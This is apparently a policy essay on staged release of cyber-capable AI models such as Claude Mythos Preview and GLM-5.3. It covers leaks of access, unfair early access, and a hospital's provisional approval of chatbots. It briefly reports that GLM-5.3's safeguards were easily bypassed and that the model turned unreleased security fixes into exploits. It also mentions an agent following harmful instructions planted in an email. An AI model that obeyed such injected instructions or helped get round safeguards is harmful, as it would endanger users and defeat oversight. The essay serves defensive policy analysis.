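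Anthropic gave defenders a few months' head start by holding back Claude Mythos Preview. Selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats GLM-5.3 as a sign that similarly capable models have arrived. The US government's testing centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the head start lasted at most 163 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 also has weak safeguards, which simple techniques bypassed 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting these weaknesses because GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, is a competitor.

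A five-month hold on a model can succeed, even though everyone knows it will end, if its purpose is to give defenders time for a specific task. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that advances in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. This would be right if a hold were meant to keep a capability from attackers permanently.

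However, defenders have to get fixes to users as well as find the flaws. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore show attackers where the flaw is before most users are protected. Developers should plan a hold on release around the date when users install the fixes, and start early enough that this happens before open models catch up.

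### Access beyond the approved group

A cap also fails if people outside the group gain access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the forum group guessed the model's location from information in an earlier leak. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

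David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had approved about 40 companies, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access. If each of 3,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one will is 95%. With 40 people, it would be 4%. Developers who set a cap should count individuals, including contractors, as well as companies.

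The risk from a leak depends as much on what leaks as on how many people could leak it. Stability AI, a British company, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage began. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was still on servers Anthropic could control, so the company could end the intrusion once it had found the route. It evidently had not done so two weeks after the announcement. This suggests that monitoring during a stage should cover who is using the model as well as what they ask it.

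### Provisional approval by employers

Employers can add a stage of their own, whatever the developer does. The imaginary hospital had about 950 people using a chatbot by the end of its nine-month review. If it had made a provisional decision within a week, about 65 people would have been using the chatbot by then. A week is too short to check everything, but long enough to decide what staff may do while the full review continues.

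The hospital might approve one chatbot for up to 100 staff, from a supplier that agrees not to train models on the hospital's data. They could use it for rotas, letters without names and general questions, but not for patients' records. Staff would have a safe tool from the first week and less reason to use a public one. Reviewers could watch how staff use the approved chatbot and read a sample of its answers.

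Limiting an agent's permissions matters more than limiting how many people use it. An agent that can read one folder but cannot send messages, make payments or delete files can do little lasting damage, even if it follows harmful instructions in a stranger's email. But it will also be less useful, so staff may be tempted to connect a more powerful agent at home. The hospital can reduce this temptation by adding permissions one at a time as the reviewers finish testing them. It should also leave a supplier's new AI feature switched off until somebody has decided whether to use it.

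The provisional approval needs an end date, because temporary arrangements are easy to leave in place, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes. A hospital could make the approval lapse after 90 days unless the reviewers renew it. By then, at the assumed rate of growth, about 160 people would be using the chatbot without a cap, or 100 in a capped trial. Taking it away from either group would be unpleasant but possible.

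Quick approval is risky because staff may take it as proof that the chatbot's answers are reliable, and total use may rise. A provisional ban is safer when hardly anyone uses a tool and its mistakes could kill. A ban can also come with a decision date, as Valere's 60-day inquiry into OpenClaw shows. But if a quarter of the doctors already consult a chatbot on their own phones, a ban may only hide that use. In that case, a limited approval gives the hospital more information and probably exposes fewer patients' records.

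### Who gets access first

Restricted access favours those the developer already knows. Large technology companies were among the first to get Mythos Preview, while most small companies had to wait. Lindner thinks attacks using AI could hurt smaller companies most, because they may be unable to keep up. Governments also affect who gets access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that after the American export controls of June 2026, some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their access to the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access to Mythos.

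The objection to staged release is weak for ordinary improvements, since a subscriber who waits two weeks for a better chatbot loses only some convenience. The objection is much stronger for a model that finds security flaws, because a hospital without the model may be open to attacks that a bank with it can prevent.

People can benefit from a restricted model without using it, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used the preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Everyone who installs the new version gets the fixes, so giving early access to the makers of widely used software helps many small companies too. But early access for those makers does not protect software that a small company wrote for itself, which only that company or its contractors will check.

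Admitting everyone at once would remove the unfairness, but attackers would get the model on the same day as the defenders. Each additional organisation also makes a leak more likely. The better remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose which people and organisations get a model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to do this. The board would choose a wider range of users, so early testing would uncover more kinds of problem. Testers could also publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut them off.

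A board would need expertise and would take time to vet applicants, which matters when an open-weight equivalent may be six months away. It could save time by setting the requirements in advance and drawing lots among the organisations that meet them, with some places kept for small hospitals, local governments and applicants abroad. A lottery would be fairer than choosing from the developer's contacts. It would also give the developer a more representative sample of users, which would better show what will go wrong when everyone else gets the model.
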